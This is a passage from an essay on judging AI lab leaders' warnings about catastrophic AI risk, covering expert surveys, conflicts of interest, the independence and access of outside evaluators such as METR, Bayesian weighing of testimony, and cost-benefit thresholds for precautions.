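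AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

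People often shorten the question when they repeat the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the result as a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). But the question the researchers answered also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

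### Who answers, and how the wording matters

Nine out of ten people invited did not take part, so the true share who would give a 10 per cent chance or more could be far from the reported 51 per cent. It would be about 5 per cent if none of the non-participants would have given that answer, and about 95 per cent if all of them would have. We can learn very little from the response rate alone, because the accuracy of the 51 per cent figure depends on whether worried people were more likely to reply.

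AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that its survey results were not distorted much by worried people being more likely to take part. It paid people about $50 to take part, and its invitation did not mention risk. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit because the survey asked about extinction. Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else, 5 per cent. People who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm.

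Who responds can greatly affect the results when a survey's topic is advertised. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI and existential risk gave a median answer of around 50 per cent to a very similar question before the event began. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may also lean towards optimism about the technology by over-representing researchers who expect a lot from their own field.

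The answers also depend on how a question is worded. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. In 2023, it asked some people about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, and others only about cases in which humans could not control the AI. The median estimate was 10 per cent for the narrower question and 5 per cent for the broader one, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the uncertainty is clearly larger than a figure like "10 per cent" suggests.

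Grace discusses another study, in which people gave chances of extinction nearly a million times lower if they had first seen examples of very rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". She notes that researchers have observed this only once, and doubts that someone who writes 5 per cent means a tiny fraction of 1 per cent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing too and links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that heavily funds work on AI risk. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please donors, and that much of the money goes to the respondents. Her reply makes deliberate bias seem less likely, but people who worry about extinction may still write questions differently from people who don't.

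*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from a team at University College London, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, Portfolio reports. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team suggests that they are not. That conclusion is too strong, because somebody can put a 10 per cent chance on catastrophe and still worry most about disinformation, which seems nearly certain. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Grace adds that the London survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, though she is defending a competing survey.

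### Do the respondents know something?

Surveying people without shares removes one reason to doubt the answers, but it does not show that the answers reflect the facts. Most academics have not seen the unreleased models, and the last AI Impacts survey closed 19 months before the break-in at Hugging Face. People who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else. This suggests that worried activists did not inflate the figure, but also that thinking harder or knowing more about the subject hardly changes what people say.

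The researchers have also read many of the same arguments. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, then by the formula for correlated sources, 1,580 respondents provide about as much information as five independent ones. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60 to 80 per cent, others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

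Forecasters with a track record are another possible check. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. It asks for specific forecasts that it can score later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey FRI ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. FRI defined this as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. If that agreement comes, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

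These dates are much later than the lab leaders', but they are not a strong reason to dismiss the leaders' claims about capability, because FRI itself has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. FRI also wrongly reported a 23 per cent probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, when its experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, FRI corrected the report after a critic noticed the error.

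An earlier FRI tournament, in 2022, did ask about extinction. Its AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups debated for months and ended up almost as far apart as they began. Both underestimated what AI could do. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' low figure for extinction may therefore rest partly on expecting slower progress, though their error about the Olympiad does not show that the figure is wrong.

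Higher probability estimates sometimes refer to smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk over several rounds, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. "Catastrophe" included losses of more than $100 billion, which the world economy could easily survive. Nearly all the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people seldom choose that work if they think the risk is trivial.

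### Are unaffiliated experts just as worried?

Alexander argues that the warnings cannot be a corporate plot because experts without ties to big AI companies are "just as concerned" as those with them. His main evidence, the AI Impacts survey, supports only the weaker claim that many researchers with no financial stake take the danger seriously. This refutes the claim that only people in the industry worry about extinction.

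Showing that the two groups are equally worried would require a direct comparison. AI Impacts came closest in 2023, when researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5 per cent. But "industry" includes every company that employs AI researchers. Portfolio reports that the leading labs are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because their staff now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample. The panel of 272 had only nine members from leading AI companies, too few for a useful comparison.

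Interviews do show a difference between researchers with and without a financial stake. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics, who don't hold shares in the companies, were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth, a claim central to Amodei's case for slowing down now.

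The gap between lab researchers and academics has at least two possible explanations. Lab researchers see better models sooner, and they also gain more from believing that their work will transform the world. Interviews with 25 people cannot separate the two. A better test would be to give a random group of academics the same access as lab researchers for a few months and ask them the same questions before and after.

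Alexander also expects researchers would give higher numbers today than in 2024. That is plausible after the events of the summer, but nobody has repeated the survey. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers in early October 2026 and found that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent preferred slower development and 34 per cent preferred faster. The samples and questions are too different for the small increase to mean much.

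### Hinton and Bengio

The most prominent people outside the companies to raise the alarm are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. More recently, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, possibly within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable to me".

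Alexander writes that neither man "was affiliated with a major AI company". For Hinton, this has been true only since May 2023. Google bought his start-up in 2013 and employed him until he resigned so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He was 75 by then, so he probably gave up less by leaving than Coxon did. But he no longer has a job or a product to protect, and his warning suggests that his life's work was partly a mistake, which most people would be reluctant to say.

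Bengio has been a professor in Montreal throughout. He co-founded Element AI, which sold AI services to businesses, and its owners sold the company in 2020. In 2025 he started LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, with about $30 million from donors who included Tallinn, the early investor in Anthropic. Like advocacy groups, LawZero depends partly on money from people who fear AI. But Bengio changed his mind in 2023, before LawZero received the donations, so they do not explain the change.

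Both men understand how neural networks learn as well as anyone. This makes them good judges of whether researchers know how to control what a model learns, but it less clearly qualifies them to predict what will happen to society. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and are short of them. LeCun has the same expertise, and worked under Hinton early in his career, but thinks the danger is exaggerated. Since three people with such similar training disagree, technical knowledge alone is unlikely to settle the matter.

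### Who pays the evaluators and who lets them in

Government testers have no shares in the labs, and AISI's test of Mythos Preview shows how useful they can be. But they usually need the developer's cooperation. In the United States, companies submit models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal agency. Its ultimate boss also has a position on the question, since Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax". Conrad Stosz, who once led CAISI, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the companies are not asking it for more oversight, and prefer to choose their own evaluators. (Stosz now works for Transluce, which is such an evaluator.)

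The labs most often choose METR as their evaluator. Sacks charges that METR is not independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. His charge covers money, people and access, and the evidence differs for each.

METR says it is funded by donations and, according to its fundraising page, cannot accept any made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that it had never taken payment from those labs for running evaluations. The companies do give it free access to models and computing credits, which are worth money and which it could hardly do its work without. The donation rule also does not exclude investors in the companies. Open Philanthropy, which funds METR according to The American Conservative, gets most of its money from one such investor, Moskovitz. Sacks therefore has a point about investors, although the labs themselves do not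 pay METR's salaries.

He also has a point about staff. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR has acknowledged that some of its employees "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. One co-author of a METR report on Anthropic received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed the offer and now requires evaluators in that position to withdraw. It also said that none of its employees owned shares in Anthropic at the time.

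These ties could bias METR in opposite directions. Friendships and job offers might make it go easy on Anthropic, while donors who fear AI might reward alarming results. Its record counts against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's argument about the risks of automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It criticized the small sample and vague questions in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and said the company had overlooked a way research might speed up.

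But that review asked for more caution, so a donor who feared AI would have liked it. A better reply to the second suspicion is a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. METR published the result even though it was embarrassing for people who expected AI to take over its own development soon. Publishing such results makes an evaluator's other findings easier to believe, just as a biased adviser is easier to believe when he speaks against his leaning.

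### What METR could and could not publish

Permission to publish matters at least as much as money. For its Frontier Risk Report in May, METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI private reports on themselves. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, but they could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed, so they could leave readers unable to check why METR called a practice dangerous.

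On 5 November, METR published another review of Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up AI development. They concluded that progress on well-defined tests was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from the models. This supports Amodei's September claim that progress had sped up, and it came from people who had been inside the company and did not work for him. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said could help competitors.

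Later that month OpenAI published its own research, with more detailed data, and found only a small increase on a similar measure, Mother Jones reports. The two companies may really differ, or the measures may. Since METR's evidence is secret, outsiders cannot tell. For now they should treat the doubling as the judgement of four well-placed people, which is better than Amodei's word alone and much weaker than published data. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but on this point the magazine's account favours OpenAI's data.)

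### Making warnings checkable

As of December 2026, embedded evaluators have made the most progress. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access broadly similar to its own risk team's. They may publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

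The November review lacked evidence about the speed of research, which does not obviously belong in any of those categories. METR had begun that work before the new terms, so its next report will show whether the terms are as generous as they sound. OpenAI has since announced teams from METR and Apollo Research.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that this is enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic can also ask the evaluators to leave, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

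Compulsory audits would remove that weakness, provided the company did not choose the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how much the choice matters in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). Factories in Gujarat, India, normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

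AI auditors would find it harder to agree on what to measure. Andrew Strait, who recently left AISI, told the Associated Press that there are no universal standards for testing the safety and security of AI like those for restaurants or aircraft. Legislators could still copy the random assignment and the common fund now, but so far they have not. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. State laws and bills in Congress are slowly adding requirements, according to Mother Jones, but access for groups like METR still depends on each company's policy.

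Protection for employees who speak out has advanced less evenly. In a June 2024 letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to report it to boards, regulators and independent experts. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, grants part of this by requiring the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. It specifically protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, when they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. That protection would not cover an engineer in another department, or anyone who went straight to the public as Coxon did. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill for federal protection in May 2025.

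Evaluators need such employees to tell them where to look, because six people can't read everything. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. But an employee who tells METR about a test that went wrong still has to trust Anthropic not to hold it against her, and a law could give her a more reliable assurance of that than Anthropic can.

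## Deciding how to act on a warning that may be true

A driver who has listened to three mechanics still has to decide whether to buy new brake pads. She doesn't have to be certain the old ones are worn, because new pads cost far less than a crash. Someone deciding how to respond to a lab leader's warning also has to act before the matter is settled. They need to estimate how likely the danger is and how likely it would have to be to justify a particular precaution.

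### A full assessment

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless governments take a certain precaution. Three lab leaders who may share a motive then warn her about it. With the illustrative inputs used so far, their warnings have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.68, which raises her estimate to 15.8 per cent.

She then hears the same warning from a professor who has no stake in AI companies or in the groups that campaign against them. If he would warn about 80 per cent of real dangers and 20 per cent of imaginary ones, his ratio is 4. Multiplying everything together gives

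posterior odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 1.68 × 4 = 0.75

which is a probability of about 43 per cent. One disinterested expert therefore moves her much further than three lab leaders do. But the professor has probably read the leaders' essays and the reports on the break-in at Hugging Face, so part of his opinion repeats what she has already counted. If that overlap cuts his ratio to 2, she ends at 27 per cent. No formula supplies the 2. She has to judge how much of his case rests on his own work.

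She should also ask how his warning reached her. Suppose that ten equally good professors study the question separately and a newspaper quotes one who is worried. Even if the danger is not real, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will warn about it. The quotation therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.12, and she should put the chance that the danger is real at about 17 per cent. She would learn more by picking an expert before she knows his opinion, or by asking all ten.

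The table shows how her final estimate depends on her starting estimate and on how likely she thinks the leaders are to be sincere. The professor's ratio stays at 2 throughout.

| Starting probability | Leaders 10% likely to be sincere | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 60% |
| 30% | 48% | 59% | 85% |

The starting probability matters most. In the middle column, raising it from 1 to 30 per cent raises the resulting probability from 3 to 59 per cent. The listener's confidence that the leaders are sincere matters less until it is close to certainty. The 60 per cent in the last column assumes that sincere leaders each form their own judgement. If they all rely on one shared judgement, it drops to 41 per cent.

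The starting probability is also what people disagree about most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, with LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The combined testimony of the leaders and the professor would move someone from 99 to 99.7 per cent, or from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Arguing over whether Altman is sincere won't settle a disagreement that large. The same survey found that experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried, so some of the gap may come from what people have read. But worried people also read more about the subject, and AI Impacts found no such difference among respondents who had thought little about it.

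A listener can easily discount the leaders' warnings twice for the same motive. The ratio of 1.68 already allows for an even chance that they would warn whatever the facts. If she also cuts her starting probability from 10 to 5 per cent because the industry tends to exaggerate, she ends at 15 per cent instead of 27. That cut would be fair if her 10 per cent had come from the leaders' earlier statements. Her confidence in the leaders' sincerity has now fallen to 7 per cent. She can use that figure when they next warn about something else, but if she uses it to reweigh the same three warnings, she discounts them twice and their ratio falls almost to 1.

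### What probability is enough

If a precaution would certainly prevent a loss, it is worth taking when

probability of the loss > cost of the precaution ÷ size of the loss

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the precaution costs $10 billion, so the threshold is 1 per cent. The listener was already at 10 per cent before anyone spoke, so the warnings don't change her decision, and she doesn't need to judge whether the leaders mean them. If the precaution costs $120 billion, the threshold is 12 per cent, and the three leaders change her decision by raising her estimate from 10 to 15.8 per cent. If it costs $300 billion, the threshold is 30 per cent, and her decision depends on whether the professor is partly repeating the leaders. She reaches 27 per cent if he is and 43 per cent if he isn't.

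Few precautions are certain to work. If one would prevent the loss only half the time, the threshold probability doubles, to 24 per cent for the $120 billion measure.

It therefore saves effort to ask how burdensome a precaution would be before arguing about the speaker. A legislator may not need to judge Amodei's motives to decide on a light reporting requirement, but she may need to for a treaty that halts the largest training runs.

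A good decision can also turn out to have been unnecessary. A listener who takes the $120 billion precaution when the probability of catastrophe is 15.8 per cent should expect about an 84 per cent chance that no catastrophe was coming. If none was, her decision will still have been reasonable, though critics will say she fell for a scare.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares the danger from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States effectively gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones calculates that if the danger falls within the next two decades, it could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a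 year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1 per cent a year was worthwhile even when he gave no weight to future generations.

Spending 1 per cent of GDP for 20 years adds up to about a fifth of one year's output. On Jones's valuation, that is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent need only believe that the money would remove a fiftieth of that risk. If they put it at 0.2 per cent, they have to believe the money would remove all of it. Nobody has measured how much risk such spending removes.

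### Price's case for a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) that people need more proof to dismiss a catastrophic risk than to take it seriously. The worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that who bears the burden of proof should depend on the harm each kind of error would do. For example, an emergency room examines many people who are not having a heart attack so that it doesn't miss one who is, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it doesn't convict the innocent. Wrongly ignoring a threat of extinction would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so Price wants anyone who dismisses such a threat, including experts, to show that they are extremely unlikely to be mistaken.

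His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to wait. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

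The comparison is somewhat too favorable to lab leaders. Boisjoly told his employer and its customer something neither wanted to hear, and Price acknowledges that he and his colleagues had designed the system they were worried about. A lab leader may profit from his warning, and he is predicting the behavior of systems that nobody has built yet.

Price was replying to the 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies. Price thinks decision makers should filter out attacks on a speaker's motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. A financial stake does bear on it, so the editors were entitled to mention it. But except in the unusual case where a warning is evidence of safety, a motive can at most reduce the leaders' likelihood ratio to 1. That leaves the listener with the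 10 per cent probability she started with, which is far too high to ignore. To justify dismissing the danger, the editors needed evidence that it was unlikely.

The weakest part of Price's argument is the standard he suggests. He takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. The listener's 10 per cent is a million times higher. With a limit that low, hardly anyone's testimony could make a difference, and she can't use the principle to decide how much to give up. She can use the threshold formula for that. A small probability justifies investigating a danger because investigation takes few resources, while halting an industry requires a much larger probability because it would sacrifice far more.

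Some people object that nobody has objective probabilities for an event like this. Price answers that NASA had no large trials to draw on either. Doing nothing is also a choice, and risk managers routinely work with rough expert judgements.

A harder objection is known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to cause astronomical harm unless his victim gives him money. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is bluffing, but the threatened harm is so large that paying still looks like the better bet. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which traces the puzzle to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, gives an example in which a probability of one in a trillion is enough to make paying the better bet. If such tiny probabilities count, anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster.

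Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That answers a listener who puts the probability at 10 per cent, but not one who agrees with LeCun. A speaker with a financial stake could also exploit the formula by exaggerating the loss. If he persuades the public that the loss would be $1,000 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the probability needed to justify the $120 billion precaution falls from 12 per cent to 0.012 per cent. Outsiders should therefore estimate the loss themselves, as Jones does using the ordinary value of a life, and apply the same standard to pandemics and nuclear war, because they can't fund precautions against every large loss that someone claims.

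### What precautions cost

Slowing AI down would also delay whatever good it could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI far beyond human ability to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". People are already dying of diseases and old age that such an AI might cure, so he concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk.

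Even on Bostrom's terms, a short delay may be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If superhuman AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. For someone who puts that risk at 15.8 per cent, this is about a twentieth of it. Whether a year's delay would achieve that depends on what researchers do with the time.

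How much risk seems worth accepting can depend heavily on the assumed benefits. In a later talk, Jones (2025) asked what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. Under one standard assumption about how people value extra consumption, the answer was 33 per cent. If people gain less from each addition to their wealth than that assumes, the answer was 2 per cent or lower, because they would rather live longer than consume more. But if AI also halved death rates, the same people would accept a 25 per cent risk. Lab leaders promise cures as well as warn of disasters, and their promises need the same scrutiny as their warnings.

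A precaution can also make things worse. *AI Safety* (2024) describes a rock climber, certain to fall, who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher, so the fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones. Similarly, safety measures might let developers build more powerful systems before one fails. The argument works only if the fall is certain, and Amodei rejects that assumption for AI. A weaker version holds without that certainty, because a company that trusts a flawed safeguard may release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

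### Separating the warning from the remedy

A person can accept a warning and still reject the plan that comes with it. Suppose the listener becomes certain that the $1 trillion catastrophe is coming. A $120 billion plan that reduces its probability by a tenth would save only $100 billion on average, so she should turn the plan down and look for a better one. To support a plan, she needs reasons to think that it would work, that its benefit exceeds its cost, and that nothing cheaper would do as well. An AI executive's experience with models may help him judge whether a plan would work, but it doesn't make him a good judge of whether it is worth the cost or how it compares with the alternatives.

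People who fear AI disagree about remedies. Kokotajlo, the researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, and five co-authors proposed in July 2026 to delay superhuman AI until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would slow research, force the labs to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would hurt any company that hopes to stay in front. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom takes seriously the possibility that AI will kill him before he is 65. Writing before Amodei called for a slowdown, he accused both Amodei and Bostrom of arguing for acceleration and called that position abhorrent.

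A listener can also consistently distrust a speaker and support a precaution he recommends. If she thinks all three leaders are purely strategic, she learns nothing from them and stays at 10 per cent, but that is still ten times the threshold for the $10 billion measure. If she suspects Amodei of bluffing, she has a further reason to want inspectors inside Anthropic, because they could expose the bluff. She might insist on different inspectors from the ones he would choose, since she can think a rule is a good idea and still ask who gains from it.

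### How people misjudge a disclosed conflict

The lab leaders' stakes are public, but listeners may not correct for them properly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found evidence of this problem in an experiment with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others, the estimators, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, while advisers earned more either when the estimators' guesses were accurate or when they were high.

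| | Adviser paid for accuracy (disclosed) | Adviser paid for high guesses (not disclosed) | Adviser paid for high guesses (disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When estimators knew about the conflict, advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, and their errors grew. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers exaggerated either to offset the discount they expected or because they felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned. A lab leader who expects readers to discount his warnings has the same reason to exaggerate them.

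The extra discounting could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the fall in estimators' pay narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The jars held $18.16 on average, so even advisers without a conflict guessed too low, and inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem. None of the houses had sold for much more than $200,000. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when they did not disclose the conflict and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

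In a 2019 replication that also used house prices, Sunita Sah again found that disclosure made advisers more biased, but she found little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised. When she pooled her data with the original study's, disclosure did leave those people financially worse off. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found deception and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure. In other experiments disclosure reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those designs made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas real advisers are often biased without knowing it. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection fits AI well, because nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe and can use it to show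 that an executive is overstating the risk.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow advice. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which advisers earned a reward if people chose the worse of two lotteries. Of the people who did not know about the reward, 52 per cent chose the worse lottery, compared with 81 per cent of those whose adviser told them about it. The people who were told trusted the adviser less, but they complied because they felt awkward about denying him the reward. In a related experiment, 52 per cent followed the advice when a third party disclosed the conflict and 84 per cent did when the adviser disclosed it. A senator meeting a chief executive in person might feel this pressure, but someone reading an essay at home feels little of it.

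People can also discount advice too much. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced trust even in good advice. Disclosure therefore doesn't reliably lead people to discount by the right amount. One remedy is to show people biased advice next to unbiased advice, which helped in a study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. A reader could similarly compare Amodei's essay with an assessment from someone without shares before deciding how much weight to give either.

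### Recognizing the common errors

Someone who thinks Amodei's motive refutes his warnings can usually say what Anthropic would gain if people believed him, but not which of his claims is false. She can test whether an objection is about his argument by asking whether she would still make it if an anonymous engineer had published the same essay.

A person who treats each repeated warning as new evidence becomes more worried with every headline, although the headlines report no new facts. If ten leaders with a shared motive warned her and she treated each as a separate source, her confidence that the warning is true would rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If she allowed for the shared motive, it should rise to only 13 per cent. She can avoid this mistake by listing the observations behind the warnings, such as the logs from Hugging Face or a company's own measurements, and counting those.

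The hardest error to notice is excusing the motives of one's own side. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists and members of the US public how much various conflicts of interest reduced their trust in a research finding. Trust fell by 28 per cent on average. Economists who study competition were more forgiving than financial economists of an expert witness who had written about antitrust law, and harsher on a financial consultant who had written about trading. Each group seemed to find the other field's conflicts more troubling than its own.

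People make this error in the AI debate when they bring up Anthropic's shares but never Nvidia's, or praise Coxon for giving up money without asking who funds the groups that spread his posts. On the illustrative figures, a denial from someone who would lose money by warning should lower a listener's estimate from 15.8 to about 11 per cent. If she likes the speaker and treats him as disinterested, she will lower it to 4.5 per cent and wrongly reject a precaution with a threshold of 8 per cent.
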